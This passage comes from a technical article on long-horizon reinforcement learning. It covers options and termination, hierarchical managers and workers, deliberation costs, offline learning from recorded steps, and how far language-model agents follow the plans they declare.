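A trained Pong agent can fail when the game is made easier. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball's height, so an agent can learn to infer that height from the paddle. In the modified version, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling toward the agent. The ball is just as visible as before, but an agent that relies on the opponent's paddle loses the information it used to position its own.

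Delfosse and colleagues chose these 15 games partly because most agents did badly on the modified versions, so 10 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often IMPALA would fail in general. On a wider set of about 30 modifications, every type of agent still did worse overall than on the original games, though IMPALA's average stayed above the level of expert players. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels handled colour changes better, but most rule changes still caused large drops in performance.

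People had another advantage: they could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the modified game, while the agents' weights were fixed. The results therefore do not show that the agents had a suitable second strategy and failed to select it. For example, a Pong agent that never learned to follow the ball could not switch to that strategy.

### Does telling the agent help?

In one well-known experiment, agents trained from scratch did cope with a sudden change. DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team trained agents on a vast range of games in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). At every step, each agent received a description of its goal, such as bringing two objects together. During training, the goal stayed the same for the whole episode.

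In a later test, the team changed the goal to its opposite partway through an episode and then changed it back. The agents did better than copies that kept receiving the old goal, and almost as well as copies whose memory the team erased at each change. Remembering what they had done under the old goal therefore seems to have hurt their performance only slightly.

The XLand agents received an explicit new goal, whereas the Atari agents had to infer the change from the screen. That may explain part of the difference, but experiments with language models show that information about a change is often not enough to make an agent switch strategy. Ye repeated one sequence of tool changes, this time telling the models in the failure message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.06 to 0.05 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.36 to 0.34 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though each model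 had only four or five runs with the new message. Lim and colleagues' request to reconsider had no more effect.

The messages that worked specified what the agent should do next. Lim and colleagues named another training method, Ye gave a rule for choosing tools, and the XLand team supplied a new goal. An agent warned only that something is wrong must still decide whether to switch and what to try, which agents often fail to do.

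Training also determines whether an agent responds to a message at all. XLand agents practised with many different goals and could not earn much reward by ignoring the description. The language models that Liu, Lin and colleagues trained on recorded actions often ignored a changed task description. An Atari agent likewise could not use an announcement that the cars had stopped if it had never seen an announcement in training. The XLand and Atari experiments differ in too many other ways to separate the two explanations. To do that, researchers would have to give the same agent the same change with and without a message it had learned to use.

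### Persisting for too long

An agent can also lose time by continuing a task for too long, and long training examples may encourage this. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) studied agents that complete software tasks by typing commands in a terminal. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger model's recorded work and varied how much of each recording it saw. They then gave each trained agent eight attempts at every task in a benchmark.

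| Tokens kept from each recording | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 24 | 78 | 10 hours |
| About 8,000 | 25 | 97 | 22 hours |
| About 12,000 | 29 | 111 | 35 hours |
| About 16,000 | 26 | 110 | 51 hours |

Agents trained on the shortest excerpts tended to give up too early. Those trained on longer excerpts learned to recover from errors, but the benefit levelled off at about 12,000 tokens. Increasing the length from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens raised the average successful run from 10.8 to 12.7 rounds of commands. In runs where the agent had to recover from an error, the average rose from 12.6 to 15.1. The number of successful attempts stayed practically the same.

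Dang and colleagues infer over-persistence from the longer runs, but they did not count how often an agent stuck with a failing strategy. Some of the extra rounds may have gone into useful checks, since the agents trained on 16,000 tokens solved fewer tasks but succeeded more consistently on those they could solve. These agents also learned only by imitation, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning on long tasks has the same effect.

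## How does hierarchical reinforcement learning shorten the problem?

Hierarchical reinforcement learning lets an agent choose among behaviours that last many steps, such as fetching iron, instead of choosing every step. The agent then makes fewer decisions between the start of a task and its outcome. It also needs a rule for when to end each behaviour, and this rule can serve as a way to switch strategies.

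### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the standard formal description. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task.) They call a reusable behaviour an option and define it by three parts:

- The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start.
- The policy π gives the probability of each action while the option runs.
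- The termination condition β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

An option for opening a door, for example, can start wherever there is a door. Its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option stops once the door is open. An option can also have a time limit, so the agent doesn't keep pushing at a locked door. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step.

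A higher-level policy picks an option, the agent follows it until it stops, and the higher-level policy picks again. The agent can learn the value of each option with a version of Q-learning. Suppose option o starts in state s and stops k steps later in state s′, and the agent collects a discounted reward R on the way. The update is

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + η[R + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)],

where η is the step size and the maximum is over the options o′ available in s′. If an option runs for 25 steps without reward and ends in a state whose best option is worth 0.9, then with γ = 0.99 the target is 0.99²⁵ × 0.9, or 0.70. One update has moved value back by 25 steps.

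### Fewer decisions

A task of 1,000 steps needs only 40 decisions if each option lasts 25 steps. The table compares an agent that has 4 actions with one that has 8 such options. The last two rows use the earlier examples of an episode in which only the first choice matters and a chain of value updates that each add an error of 0.01.

| | Single actions | Options of 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 40 |
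| Possible sequences | about 10⁶⁰² | about 10³⁶ |
| Episodes needed to bring the noise down to the level of the signal | about 999 | about 39 |
| Accumulated error in the first value | 10 | 0.4 |

Even 10³⁶ sequences are far too many to try at random, so an agent with these options still needs rewards along the way or some other guidance. If each option lasted 200 steps, the task would take 5 decisions, with only 32,768 possible sequences.

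An agent that uses options still discounts reward for every time step, because the update includes the factor γᵏ, where k is the number of steps the option lasts. If the designer instead discounts once per decision, with γ = 0.99, a reward 40 decisions away keeps 67% of its weight, but the agent has no reason to prefer a quick option to a slow one.

An agent restricted to options has fewer possible sequences because it can no longer produce most behaviours, and it fails if no combination of its options reaches the goal. Sutton and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world of four rooms and eight options, each of which takes the agent to one of a room's hallway exits. When the goal was in a hallway, two rounds of planning with these options gave every state an accurate value, while two rounds with single moves covered only the cells within two steps of the goal. When the goal was in the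 middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not fully solve the task because they lead only to hallways.

Adding the four single moves to the options solved the problem, and nearly correct values still spread through the whole grid within four rounds. But the single moves also bring back all the sequences that the options had excluded. Sutton and colleagues note that extra options can slow planning, for example if the initial value estimates are too optimistic.

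An option can also fit a task only roughly. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, gives the example of an agent with a skill for opening doors. If a door sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle, the skill may fail where a policy that controls each movement could succeed.

### Dropping an option early

An agent that must finish each option before choosing another is slow to react. If each option lasts 25 steps, the agent makes its next decision on average about 12 steps after its situation changes.

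Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent can do better than running each option to completion, without learning anything new. Let Q(s, o) be the value of continuing option o in state s, and V(s) the value of letting the higher-level policy choose again. If the agent drops its option whenever Q(s, o) < V(s), its expected return does not fall from any state, and it rises from every state that may lead to such an interruption.

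To see why, suppose the agent interrupts only once and then goes back to choosing options as before. The interruption raises its expected return from Q(s, o) to V(s). The same argument applies to every further interruption.

In one example, an agent crosses an open space using options that each lead to one of seven landmarks. The best route from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. With interruptions, the agent turns toward the next landmark before it reaches the current one and needs 474 steps. The shortest possible route takes 425, so interrupting removes 72% of the extra steps that the options caused.

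If the options represent strategies, the same comparison can make the agent switch strategies. Suppose a Crafter agent is on its way to collect iron when its health drops. If continuing is now worth 2 and going back to the grassland to eat is worth 4, the agent turns back at once.

The guarantee holds only if the agent's values are correct for the current environment. In the maze where lava became safe, an agent that still gave the shortcut a low value would follow the long route to the end every time. Interruption therefore solves only part of the switching problem, because the agent still has to notice the change and update its values.

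Sutton and colleagues also describe a way to update the values of options that the agent is not following. After each action, the agent updates every option whose policy would have chosen the same action. In the four-room world, an agent that moved at random learned the values of the hallway options without ever selecting one. But the value of an alternative strategy stays out of date if the strategy requires actions that the agent never takes.

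Noisy value estimates cause the opposite problem. If two options are equally good and the errors in their estimates vary randomly from step to step, the one the agent isn't following will look better about half the time. The agent may then keep switching between them for no benefit.

### Managers and workers

In a manager-worker design, the higher-level policy, or manager, sets a subgoal instead of choosing from a fixed list of options. A lower-level policy, the worker, then chooses the actions to reach that subgoal. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced an early version, called feudal reinforcement learning, in 1992. Luo notes in the lecture slides *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that the manager sees less detail than the worker.

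The two levels usually learn from different rewards. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) describes a method by Kulkarni and colleagues in which the upper level learns from the task's reward and the lower level learns from an internal reward for reaching its subgoal. If the upper level sets a new subgoal every 25 steps, the lower level gets feedback within 25 steps, even if the task gives no reward until step 1,000.

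A worker with its own reward may reach a subgoal in a way that harms the overall task. For example, a worker rewarded only for reaching the iron has no reason to avoid the zombies on the way, as long as it arrives alive. The manager can learn not to set such subgoals, but it can't directly correct how the worker reaches them.

Training both levels together is also difficult because the effects of the manager's choices change as the worker learns. Suppose fetching iron is worth 10 points and gathering wood is worth 3, and the worker succeeds at gathering wood 90% of the time.

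| Worker's success rate at fetching iron | Expected points from choosing iron | Expected points from choosing wood |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (early in training) | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 80% (later) | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Early in training, the manager correctly learns to choose wood. As the worker improves, the manager's records of failed attempts to get iron become misleading. If the manager stops choosing iron altogether, the worker gets no practice at it and may never reach the 27% success rate at which iron becomes the better choice. The agent is then stuck gathering wood, even though each level has responded sensibly to the other.

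The theory of options avoids this difficulty by assuming a fixed set of options. In practice, designers can train the worker first and then freeze it, or let it learn more slowly than the manager. Training the worker first requires knowing in advance what it should practise.

### Learning options from the task itself

In the rooms and landmark examples, the researchers designed the options by hand. Option-critic, introduced by Bacon and colleagues, learns them from the task's reward. The designer sets only the number of options, and each one can start in any state. Policy gradients adjust each option's policy and termination condition while the agent learns to choose among the options.

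The rule for stopping an option resembles interruption. Option-critic lowers the probability of stopping in a state if Q(s, o) − V(s) is positive, meaning that continuing is better than choosing again, and raises it if the difference is negative. In the four-room world, the learned options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways were useful. After 1,000 episodes the researchers moved the goal, and option-critic recovered faster than two agents that used single actions.

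Over longer training, however, the options tend to shrink until each lasts only one step. Single actions are enough to achieve the highest possible return, so maximizing return alone does not favor longer options. If the higher-level policy always picks the option with the highest value, then V(s) equals that value and Q(s, o) − V(s) can never be positive, so the updates can raise the probability of stopping but never lower it.

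*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) explains that options can also fail in the opposite way, when one option takes over the whole task and never stops. Both failures turn the agent back into an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* (2022) describes both as common when an agent learns from a single task. Its method trains the agent on more tasks than there are options, so the agent has to stop and combine options to solve them all.

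### Charging for a switch

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, proposed a deliberation cost, a small penalty each time the agent ends an option. The penalty represents the computation needed to choose a new one. With a cost c, the method lowers the probability of stopping whenever

Q(s, o) − V(s) + c

is positive. The agent therefore keeps its option unless choosing again is better by more than c. If continuing is worth 5.00 and choosing again is worth 5.01, a cost of 0.02 is enough to make it continue. This also prevents switches that are due only to small errors in the value estimates.

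Harb and colleagues tested the cost on four Atari games. Without it, the probability that an option would stop rose quickly to 100%. With it, options in the maze-like game Amidar lasted a long time and ended mostly at intersections, where the agent has to choose a direction. The table shows final scores for the version that considers only the immediate cost of a switch.

| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
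|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate penalty for switching raised scores in all four games, and a higher one lowered them again. The exact figures call for some caution because scores varied erratically with the size of the penalty in a second version, which also accounts for penalties on future switches. In Hero, they ranged from 0 to 19,745.

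A fixed switching penalty that is too high can lock the agent into an inferior strategy. The right penalty also depends on the game, since 0.02 matters little where values run into the hundreds. *The Termination Critic* (2019) instead trains options to end in predictable places.

*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) lets the cost of switching options vary with the situation. The target for this cost is the current option's value minus that of the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. For example, if the current option has a value of 10 and the best alternative has a value of 7, the target is 3. If the values are reversed, the target is zero. The agent has to learn this cost separately, because if it set the cost to maximise its own return, it would choose zero.

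They tested the method on Pinball, in which the agent steers a ball past obstacles to a target. After the target moved, the agent succeeded in 52% of its first ten episodes, compared with 18% for an agent with a fixed cost. The result comes from ten training runs per method on a small navigation task. The method also depends on how quickly the agent updates its values. Just after a change, the old option may still have by far the highest estimated value, so the cost of dropping it is high when the agent needs to switch.

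### Finding options inside a pretrained model

Klissarov and colleagues point out that discovering good options can take more experience than solving the task without them. An agent can save some of that effort by extracting options from recorded behaviour. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) did this in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They used a sequence model, a network that predicts the next item in a sequence, in this case the actions of expert agents. It works on the same principle as a language model but is much smaller and was not trained on text.

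The experiments used two kinds of task. In the first, an agent on a grid of 7 by 7 cells has to visit coloured cells in a set order within 100 steps. In the second, the agent has to do the same on a smaller grid within 500 steps, while moving a simulated four-legged robot by controlling the force at each of its eight joints. Visiting a wrong colour ends the episode, and the only reward is 1 point for completing the whole sequence.

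The method has three stages:

1. The researchers train the sequence model on recordings of experts that carry out shorter sequences. The recordings contain no rewards and no labels for the subgoals.
2. They freeze this model and add a controller that changes its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The controller learns to steer the model so that it predicts the experts' actions more accurately.
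3. They freeze most of the controller as well. A new policy then learns by reinforcement which steering signals to send. The researchers call this stage internal reinforcement learning.

The controller works with a code zₜ, a short list of numbers that stands for the current behaviour. At each step it proposes a new code z̃ₜ and mixes it with the previous one:

zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁.

The switching signal βₜ lies between 0 and 1, where values near 0 continue the old behaviour and values near 1 replace it. A second network turns the code into a matrix Uₜ, which changes the activations e to e + Uₜe. During the second stage, the controller receives the whole recording, including future steps, because the first few steps toward a red cell may look like steps toward a green one. The switching signal uses only the past, so it also works during play.

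The controller's switching signal stayed near 0 and jumped to almost 1 when the experts changed subgoals, even though the controller was trained without labels for those changes. Each code therefore worked like an option, and the switching signal worked like the option's termination condition.

In the third stage, the new policy picks a code and keeps it until the switching signal exceeds a threshold. The test task on the grid was a sequence of 12 colours made up of six familiar pairs in a new order, so the policy needs about six decisions instead of up to 100. If the codes corresponded exactly to the four possible pairs, random choices would produce the right order about once in 4,096 attempts. Sampling single actions from the pretrained model solved the test tasks only about once in a million attempts.

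Kobayashi and colleagues compared internal reinforcement learning with four alternatives:

| Alternative | Main difference |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single actions, starting from the pretrained model | No higher level |
| CompILE, an earlier hierarchical method | Finds behaviours from the raw recordings instead of the model's activations |
| Controller that switches at every step | Behaviours do not last |
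| Controller trained together with the sequence model | Sequence model not frozen |

Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate on both test tasks, while all four alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes. These results are medians over 30 runs per method. The researchers plot the success rates but don't state the final figures. For the robot, they divide the agent's success rate by the expert's, which was 70%, so a plotted score of 100% means the agent did as well as the expert.

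The controller that switched at every step also succeeded fairly often at the start, but it could not learn a better policy from these successes. Easier exploration therefore doesn't fully explain why the method works. Making fewer decisions probably also helped with credit assignment. The controller trained together with the sequence model usually switched only once, at the very beginning, much as option-critic ends up using a single option.

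The codes can redirect the robot partway through a run, but not reliably. When the researchers inserted a code for a particular colour while the robot was heading elsewhere, the share of runs that reached that colour rose from 23% to 36%. For a move from one colour to another that never occurred in the training data, the share rose from 10% to 24%.

The tasks also suited the method unusually well. Kobayashi and colleagues built them as chains of subgoals, and the recordings came from experts that pursued those same subgoals. The researchers advise caution because the setting was so controlled. A task without such clear parts, or recordings that lack the necessary behaviours, would be a harder test.

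The experiments also did not test whether an agent can abandon a failing strategy. The controller learned from successful recordings when to switch, and the experts in them rarely turned back, so it had many examples of moving on after reaching a subgoal but few or none of giving up on one. The switching network then stayed frozen during reinforcement learning.

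## How much does hierarchy help, and when does it fail?

Hierarchical agents have learned tasks where flat agents, which choose every action with a single policy, made almost no progress. But flat agents can get much of the same benefit from better exploration and multi-step updates. General-purpose hierarchical methods also tend to fail when their subgoals don't match the structure of the task.

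### Better exploration or easier learning?

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, investigated why hierarchy helps. They gave a simulated four-legged robot four tasks: walking through a U-shaped corridor, pushing an obstacle aside to reach a target, and pushing a small block to a target, once in the open and once in a maze. Hierarchical methods could learn these tasks, while flat agents made almost no progress in 10 million steps.

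In HIRO, the best of the hierarchical methods, a manager sets a new target position every 10 steps and a worker controls the joints. This could make learning easier, because the manager makes fewer decisions and chooses positions instead of joint forces. It could also improve exploration, because an agent that keeps to one direction for several steps gets further. An agent that takes 1,000 steps, each in a random direction, typically ends up about 32 steps from where it started. If it keeps each direction for 10 steps, it typically ends up about 100 steps away.

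Nachum and colleagues first tested the effects of hierarchy on training and exploration separately. For training, it mattered only that the manager learned from stretches longer than one step, and this made a large difference in just two tasks. Longer-lasting subgoals helped exploration in three tasks. But agents that picked a new subgoal at every step often still made progress, so subgoal duration could not explain the whole gap between hierarchical and flat agents.

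The researchers then trained a flat agent alongside the hierarchical one. The flat agent took 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and the rest from its own. With three-step updates, it did about as well as the hierarchical agent in three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. A flat agent that used multi-step updates but learned only from its own experience made almost no progress. The hierarchical agent's main advantage was therefore the experience it collected.

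If so, a flat agent that explores well should succeed on its own. Nachum and colleagues tested two ways of exploring:

- In Explore & Exploit, one policy learns the task and another learns to reach random positions. Every few steps, the agent picks one of them at random to take control, with an 80% chance for the task policy.
- In Switching Ensemble, five policies all learn the task and take control at random for a few steps each.

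Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each matched the hierarchical agent in three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short when the robot had to push a block through the maze, and Switching Ensemble fell short when the robot had to push the obstacle aside. Both methods usually worked better when the agent kept the same policy for several steps than when it chose a policy at every step.

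These results don't show that hierarchy is unnecessary. The first flat agent relied on a hierarchical one to collect useful data, and neither exploration method matched hierarchy on every task. Explore & Exploit still has a separate policy for reaching positions, as a hierarchy does, and it did worse when the researchers merged its two policies into one network. The researchers also didn't test whether skills learned in one task speed up learning in another, which may be one of the main reasons to use a hierarchy.

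### Learning from a billion recorded steps

An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings never explores, so hierarchy can help it only if hierarchy has benefits beyond exploration. Park and colleagues, whose combination-lock experiment showed how value errors accumulate, also studied such agents on four hard tasks with simulated robots. In one, a robot arm has to rearrange eight cubes. In two others, it has to solve Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button also changes its neighbours, on boards of different sizes. In the fourth, a humanoid robot has to walk through a giant maze.

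The recordings came from scripted controllers that moved cubes, pressed buttons or walked through the maze without any particular goal. The datasets ranged from 1 million to 1 billion steps. The researchers removed other difficulties as far as they could. For example, they gave agents exact positions instead of camera images and left out test goals that were too unlike the recorded data.

Four standard methods, one based on imitation and three on reinforcement learning, often stopped improving far below a 100% success rate as the data grew. None solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with the eight cubes. Park and colleagues enlarged one method's network about 35 times, to 591 million parameters, and training it took eight days. The larger network helped somewhat on some tasks but sometimes performed worse. The same methods could solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects,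 using data from the same kind of scripted controller, so poor data probably doesn't explain the failures.

The researchers then shortened the chain of value estimates with multi-step updates, split the policy into two levels, or did both. Each level of a hierarchical policy learns a simpler function, because one level chooses a nearby subgoal and the other only has to reach it.

| Method | Shorter value chain | Hierarchical policy | Result |
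|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step version of a standard method (SAC+BC) | Yes | No | Much better than the one-step version on many tasks |
| Hierarchical imitation | No value function | Yes | Much better than flat imitation, but on a different set of tasks |
| HIQL | No | Yes | Little or no success on at least one task |
| SHARSA | Yes | Yes | The only method to make real progress on all four |

SHARSA, the researchers' own method, chooses an action in three steps:

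1. A high-level policy, trained by imitation, proposes several states that the recorded behaviour might reach n steps later.
2. A value function scores these states, and the agent takes the best one as its subgoal.
3. A low-level policy, also trained by imitation, picks an action that leads toward the subgoal.

The value function learns from the rewards over n recorded steps plus γⁿ times the estimated value of the state where they end. Because it estimates how well the recorded behaviour would do rather than the best possible behaviour, it avoids Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values. In a variant called double SHARSA, the agent also uses values to choose among low-level actions.

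The multi-step comparison is especially clear because the two versions used the same network and, apart from the length of the updates, the same training objective. It also agrees with Nachum and colleagues, who found that multi-step updates gave flat agents most of the training benefit of hierarchy. But hierarchy had a further benefit on the eight-cube task, where methods with a flat policy almost never succeeded. Better exploration can't explain the difference, since no agent collected its own data. A likely reason is that a flat policy has to relate each joint movement to the final arrangement of all eight cubes.

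No method mastered all four tasks, even with a billion steps, and in some cases more data lowered SHARSA's success rate. A second level divides the number of value updates by n, but that number still grows in proportion to the length of the task. SHARSA also assumes that the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches. This is reasonable for recordings of a scripted arm that places each cube competently but in a random order. If the arm were clumsy, the low-level policy would learn its clumsy movements.

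### The same puzzle with more moves

Long tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so a failure on one may have little to do with its length. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of length by building tasks that follow the same rules and differ only in the number of actions required. In Sudoku, they varied the number of empty cells. They worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, according to labindex's *horizon length*.

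Longer tasks alone made reinforcement learning unstable. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that training on the longer puzzles ended in a sudden collapse in performance. Kim and colleagues tried macro actions, which let the model carry out several actions in one reply, such as filling in three Sudoku cells. They also tried subgoals, which divide the task into parts that can be checked, such as one 3-by-3 block of the grid. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that these changes made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Macro actions worked better when the model could decide how many actions to group.

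Subgoals can let a model earn rewards more often. Suppose a model fills in each cell of a puzzle correctly 95% of the time, and the puzzle has 45 empty cells. If a single mistake spoils the puzzle, the model solves it in about 10% of attempts. It fills in a block with five empty cells correctly 77% of the time, so it often earns a reward if each correct block is rewarded. A mistake in the last block also no longer reduces the reward for correct moves in the first.

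Macro actions that fill in three cells per reply cut 45 replies to 15, but the chance of solving the puzzle is still 10% if the model is no more accurate on each cell. The improvement must have another source, perhaps the shorter record of past moves that the model has to read or the smaller number of separate decisions to assign credit to. Labindex reports that performance eventually collapsed when the researchers lengthened the horizon again during training, which supports the view that the horizon itself causes the instability.

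Models trained with a shortened horizon also did better on tasks longer than any they had trained on. In WisPaper's example, a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve puzzles with 45. It did less well on puzzles that required a solving technique it had never practised.

Transfer to longer tasks can also fail badly. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), the same small model learned four-step workflows by imitation and completed all of them, but it completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and none with 16 steps. When all earlier steps were correct, the model chose the right action on steps after the fourth 69% of the time in eight-step workflows and 50% of the time in 16-step ones.

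These figures explain the drop well, since four further steps at 69% accuracy give a 22% chance of success, close to the measured 25%, and twelve steps at 50% give almost no chance. Longer tasks gave the model more chances to make errors, and it also became much less accurate at each step, perhaps partly because the longer workflows contained more material to keep track of. This model learned by imitation and without macro actions, so its failure does not contradict Kim and colleagues, but it shows that success on short tasks does not guarantee success on longer ones.

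### Plans that agents write and then abandon

A language model can write its own subgoals. *HiMAC* (2026) describes a two-level agent in which a planner writes a list of subgoals in ordinary language and an executor chooses actions for the current subgoal. Many simpler agents write a plan at the start and keep it in their context as they choose each action, but nothing in the harness makes them follow it.

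In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents of the simpler kind follow their plans. They took three language models, did no further training, and gave them household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) and web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena). They checked automatically whether the steps of each plan appeared in the agent's actions in the declared order.

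The paper reports that about 22% to 45% of runs kept the structure of the plan on three of the benchmarks, although its detailed results include one model at 12% on SWE-bench. On WebArena, 42% to 68% of runs did. On ALFWorld, agents kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

These percentages are rough. The automatic check agreed only weakly with two human annotators (kappa of 0.31 and 0.34), and the annotators agreed about as weakly with each other (0.35). An agent may also have good reason to leave a plan when it learns something new. It would be more useful to know whether agents solve more tasks when the harness enforces a plan.

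Oota and colleagues built four harnesses, each of which enforces a different kind of plan. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld.

| How the agent works | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No declared plan | 44% |
| Declared plan, not enforced | 48% |
| Fixed plan, followed without changes | 56% |
| One step at a time, with the plan revised along the way | 63% |
| Subgoals handed to separate workers | 84% |
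| Several plans carried out, best result selected | 92% |

The rise from 48% to 92% overstates the effect of enforcing a plan, because the last harness also gets several attempts at each task. But extra attempts don't explain the whole rise. When the researchers gave agents without a plan three attempts and selected the best result in the same way, the agents' success rate on ALFWorld was still 12 to 38 percentage points lower, depending on the model. The 84% is the better figure for hierarchy itself. With three attempts, the hierarchical harness reached 96%.

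It is less clear why the hierarchical harness works so well. DeepSeek-V4 solved 84% of the ALFWorld tasks but finished every step of its hierarchical plan in only 37%, so it often reached the goal without completing the plan. Ratings of how good a plan looked were also barely correlated with success (at most 0.18). Working on one subgoal at a time may therefore matter more than having an excellent plan.

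Enforcing a plan helped most on long tasks, and its effect varied widely between benchmarks. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 fixed 44% of the bugs with the hierarchical harness, 36% with an unenforced plan and 38% with no plan. On Mind2Web, it completed 4.1% of the tasks with the hierarchical harness and 5.8% without a plan.

The models still had trouble choosing the right kind of plan. When DeepSeek-V4 chose for itself, it solved 72% of the ALFWorld tasks, fewer than it would have if it had always used the hierarchical harness. Across all models and benchmarks, there was no reliable evidence that the models matched the kind of plan to the task better than random choices with the same overall frequencies. Worked examples in the prompt often helped, by up to 16 percentage points. The agents had to keep one kind of plan for the whole task, so the experiment did not test whether they could recognise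 a poor choice and switch.

### Subgoals that do not fit the task

The robot tasks in *Exploring Long-Horizon Reasoning with Deep RL in Combinatorially Hard Tasks* are difficult because the agent must choose the order in which to visit a set of zones, though moving from one zone to the next is fairly simple. Depending on the task, the agent must visit all the zones as quickly as possible, reach each one before its deadline, or make them all the same colour when each visit changes a zone's colour. Exploration was not the obstacle in these tasks, so hierarchy had to help in some other way.

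For example, suppose an agent starts at position 0 on a line and has to visit zones at −2, 1 and 10. If it always goes to the nearest unvisited zone, it walks from 0 to 1, back to −2 and then to 10, a distance of 16. If it goes to −2 first and then to 10, it passes 1 on the way and walks only 14. The first move of the shorter route looks worse because it takes longer to reach the first reward.

General-purpose hierarchical methods did no better than PPO with a flat policy. Methods that learned a set of skills often ended up using only one. A hand-designed hierarchy, in which the manager chose the next zone and the worker learned to walk there, clearly outperformed every other method tested.

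With three zones, the hand-designed manager chooses among only six orders in which to visit them. A manager that sets nearby positions as subgoals also makes fewer decisions than a flat agent, but it needs many to reach a single zone, and no single decision determines which zone comes next. The designers had already solved part of the problem by telling the agent which decisions mattered, so the result is good evidence that a well-chosen hierarchy helps, but it gives little reason to expect an agent to find one by itself. Nachum and colleagues likewise gave their manager positions as subgoals, which suited a walking robot.

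Discounting caused some of the flat agents' trouble, but standard PPO tends to be unstable without it. The researchers changed PPO's value function to predict both the mean and the variance of the return. Without discounting, this version did at least as well as standard PPO did at any discount factor, but it did not match the hand-designed hierarchy.

### When short segments hide the right choice

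Shortening the horizon can also remove the information an agent needs. Nidadala and Guthi (2026) prove this in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* for agents that learn only from short segments of recorded episodes. Their simplest counterexample works for segments of any length, but three steps are enough to illustrate it.

An episode has five steps. At the start, the agent chooses L or R. Either choice leads into the same corridor of four states, s₁ to s₄, where only one action is possible. After s₄, the agent receives a reward of 1 if it chose L and 0 if it chose R. The training data consist of three-step segments that begin at s₁, so they leave out both the first choice and the final reward. Every segment is the same:

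s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → s₄, with rewards 0, 0, 0.

A second environment could have identical segments but reward R instead. A learning method that sees only the segments must behave the same way in both environments. If it chooses L with probability q, it is right with probability q in the first and 1 − q in the second, so it can't do better than chance in both, no matter how much data it has or how large its network is.

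Segments can mislead an agent even when they include its choices. In a second counterexample, the agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0, and taking the 1 even once leads to a heavy penalty at the end. With ten choices and a penalty of 100, an agent that always takes the 1 finishes with −90, and one that never does finishes with 0. A method that adds up only the rewards from the ten choices would rank the first agent higher.

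The proof does not apply to every method that shortens the horizon. SHARSA, for example, adds an estimate of the value of the state at the end of each segment, so it can pass information from one segment to the previous one. Suppose the segments cover the whole episode and the corridor is red after L and blue after R. The agent can learn from the last segments that the end of the red corridor has value 1 and the end of the blue one has value 0. Further updates carry these values back to the first choice.

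This method also fails if the corridor looks the same after both choices. Suppose half of the recorded episodes began with L. Without discounting, the agent values every state in the corridor at 0.5, the average of 1 and 0, so L and R look equally good. One-step updates have the same problem. To learn that L is better, the agent has to connect the final reward with the first choice, either by learning from complete episodes or by remembering that choice through the corridor.

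## What does memory fix, and what does it leave?

Memory lets an agent act on information it can no longer see. In the corridor that looks the same after either choice, an agent that remembers its first choice can learn which one leads to the reward. But memory helps much less with tracing a late reward back to an early action, and it can preserve outdated information. Language-model agents often have the information they need in their context and still fail to act on it.

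### How agents remember

A common recurrent network, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), updates each number in its list of remembered values, the state, by

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜh̃ₜ,

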